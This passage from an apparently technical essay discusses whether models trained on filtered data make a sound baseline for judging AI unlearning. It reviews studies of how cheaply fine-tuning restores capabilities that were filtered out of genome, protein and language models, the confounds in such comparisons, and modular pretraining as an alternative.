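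Studies of biological sequence models, which work on genetic or protein sequences, seem at first to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter genome model that had been trained on filtered data. On one test, the missing ability returned after 0.72 hours on an H100 chip. On another, 28.9 hours closed much of the gap with models trained on unfiltered data. Recovery was weaker on material less closely related to the fine-tuning data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned a genome model trained on filtered data, and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit.

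Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the model Black and colleagues used would have done without the filter. They therefore trained filtered and unfiltered versions of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the filtered models restored nearly all the lost performance. It cost more for larger models, but less than $80 even for the largest.

These results are closer to those of *Deep Ignorance* in dollar cost than they look. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the two genome tests cost about $3 and $116, and they estimate under $100 for the filtered language model. The main difference may be in the data. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant sequences are public, whereas retraining a language model may require paying experts to write or collect the text. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*,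 from the policy research institute GovAI, draws on both 2025 studies and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them.

Filtering material out of the training data increases the fine-tuning or prompting needed to unlock a capability, by an amount that depends on how much the model already learned from the remaining data. A filtered model usually still knows the language and neighboring subjects, which a network with random weights would also have to learn, so it isn't a natural zero point for measuring capabilities.

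The baseline helps with choosing a budget. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unlearned model would count as capable in biology, and the filtered ones would not, under any limit from 50 steps to just under 325. Under a limit of 400, all the models would count as capable, so the result would not be evidence of what the unlearned model had kept.

### Problems with the baseline

Filtering changes more than whether a model sees the hazardous material. If a developer removes 8% of the documents, the filtered model must either train on less text or train on something in their place. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, while Chen, Tucker and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. The filter also removes harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, only 44% of what the *Deep Ignorance* classifier flags is hazardous, and the list of terms without the classifier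 is presumably less accurate. A model that missed so much ordinary biology would learn the hazardous part more slowly, so comparing an unlearned model with it would overstate how much the unlearned model had retained.

The speed of relearning can also depend on things other than knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that complete filtering makes a model's weights independent of the excluded data but doesn't determine how easily the model will learn that data later. In the paper, rewriting some of the *Deep Ignorance* models' weights without changing their outputs changed which model relearned more slowly. The result applies to the paper's particular fine-tuning runs, but it means that part of a filtered model's resistance could come from how its weights happen to be arranged.

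Developers can also slow relearning on purpose, either through pretraining itself or with defenses added afterward. *DETER* (November 2026) describes a pretraining method meant to suppress a subject and increase the fine-tuning needed to learn it later. A model trained this way might relearn more slowly than the baseline even if it had kept some of the material.

Chance also affects the comparison. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once because pretraining is expensive, so they can't say how much the effort needed to recover the capability would vary between training runs. A careful comparison would need several filtered and several unfiltered models.

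Training even one filtered copy of the largest models is usually too expensive. Anthropic describes the cost of training separate versions of a frontier model as prohibitive. The largest language models in these comparisons, the *Deep Ignorance* models, have about one-seventeenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. Extrapolating from small models is risky because studies have found opposite trends as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens.

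Developers can save compute by building the baseline into the model. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive subject and train it mainly on text about that subject. Switching a module off gives roughly the model that filtering out that text would have produced, so one training run can replace the five that their five combinations of subjects would otherwise need. The match held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training text was left unlabeled, switching off the modules removed the subjects more thoroughly than filtering did.

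A developer who trained a large model this way could compare an unlearned copy with one whose module is off. The copy with its module off would only approximate a model that never saw the material, because text on the sensitive subject sometimes changes the shared weights too. Developers also can't expect the same result from adding such modules after pretraining. According to the Alignment Forum version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.
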